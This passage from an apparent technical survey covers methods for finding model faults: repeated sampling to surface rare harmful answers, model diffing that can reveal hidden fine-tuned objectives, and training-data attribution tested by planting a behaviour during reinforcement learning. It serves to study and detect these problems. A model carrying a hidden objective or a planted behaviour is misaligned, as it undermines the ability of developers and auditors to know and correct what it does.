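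Testing a model with only one answer per request can miss harmful answers that it gives rarely. Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose the most likely next token. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Small changes in wording also mattered. For one request, rewording raised the chance of a harmful answer from Phi-4 from 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in 1,000.

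Angell and colleagues also report accurate forecasts of the worst case on unseen prompts. Their test differed from that of Schwarzer and Niekum, whose findings seem to contradict theirs. They wrote 25 versions of each of 309 requests and split the versions at random, so nearly every request in the unseen set also had a version in the sample. Their result shows that forecasting works when the sample includes every kind of prompt, which a developer can't usually guarantee.

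A developer should also check that the fitted line is stable. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) proposes testing how well the curve fits and whether the estimate changes with the cut-off for extreme scores.

### Comparing two versions of a model

Replays can also show what has changed between two models, even if the developer has no list of failures to look for. The developer gives both versions the same prompts and asks a language model to describe how their answers differ. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues compared this approach with one that looks for differences in sparse autoencoder features in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026). An improved version of the language-model approach did about as well, and typically described differences at a more general level. It needs only the models' answers, not the activations that sparse autoencoder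 features require.

Answers can miss a change that is still small. Suppose that, in some context, training raises the probability of the word "goblin" from 1 in a million to 1 in 10,000. A sample of 1,000 answers from the new version has a 90% chance of not containing the word. But anyone who can see the probabilities will notice at once that one has risen a hundredfold:

log(1/10,000) − log(1/1,000,000) = log 100 = 4.6

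*Diff Mining* (2026) describes a method that runs both versions on the same reference text, records the scores they give to possible next tokens, and collects the tokens whose scores differ most. These tokens can reveal what a model was fine-tuned to do even when the text is unrelated to the fine-tuning. The method found hidden objectives in harder settings where an earlier method had failed. It requires both models' token scores but not their activations.

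If the new model has a different design, its activations don't correspond directly to the old model's. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) handles this by training one dictionary of features on both models, with some features reserved for each. This method requires activations from both models, so it is mainly an option for developers and for researchers working with open models.

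Comparing a new model with an earlier version narrows the search for faults considerably, because the two will usually behave alike in most ways. But many of the differences will be improvements, and the comparison will not reveal a fault that both versions share, such as miscalculating the length of journeys that run past midnight.

### Searching the training data

Once a developer has found a failure, the training data may show where it came from. Sometimes a simple text search is enough. This worked for replies in the wrong language, but only because someone already had a good idea of what to look for. Training-data attribution is meant to find the responsible examples without such a guess.

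A common approach uses gradients. Training on an example z changes the parameters by a small step, −η∇L(z), where L is the loss and η sets the size of the step. To a first approximation, that step changes the loss on an unwanted answer y by:

change in loss on y ≈ −η × ∇L(y) · ∇L(z)

A large positive product of the two gradients means that training on z made y more likely. The developer calculates this product for every candidate and inspects the highest-scoring ones.

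For the example model, one gradient has 120 billion numbers and takes up 240 GB, so gradients for a million candidate examples would take up 240 petabytes without compression. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) adds that each example's effect is spread thinly over all those parameters, which makes it hard to distinguish from noise. The paper instead uses gradients with respect to activations, which have only 10,000 numbers per token at one layer of the example model.

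In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) train one copy of the model slightly towards the unwanted answer and another slightly away from it, then look for the training examples whose loss changes most. This avoids storing gradients, but each copy has to process every candidate example. For a million examples of 2,000 tokens, each copy would process two billion tokens, as many as the example service handles in a day.

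High scores can be misleading because the product of two gradients depends on their sizes as well as their directions. Nautiyal (2026), in *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, tested this by planting a behaviour in a 1.5-billion-parameter model during reinforcement learning, so that the responsible training steps were known. Ranking the steps by gradient size alone did 4.2 to 4.5 times as well as chance. In two of three training runs, this matched or beat the best method that used information about the behaviour.

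An attribution method can therefore seem successful when it has only found the steps that changed the model most. One signal did hold up in all three runs, but a developer would already need to know the trigger to use it, because it compares gradients at the trigger tokens with gradients where the behaviour occurs.

All these methods require the training data, and the gradient methods also require the model's parameters. Outside investigators rarely have either for a leading commercial model. Even the developer can search the wrong part of the data, as the auditing agents did when they looked in the later training data for a cause that was in the earlier data.
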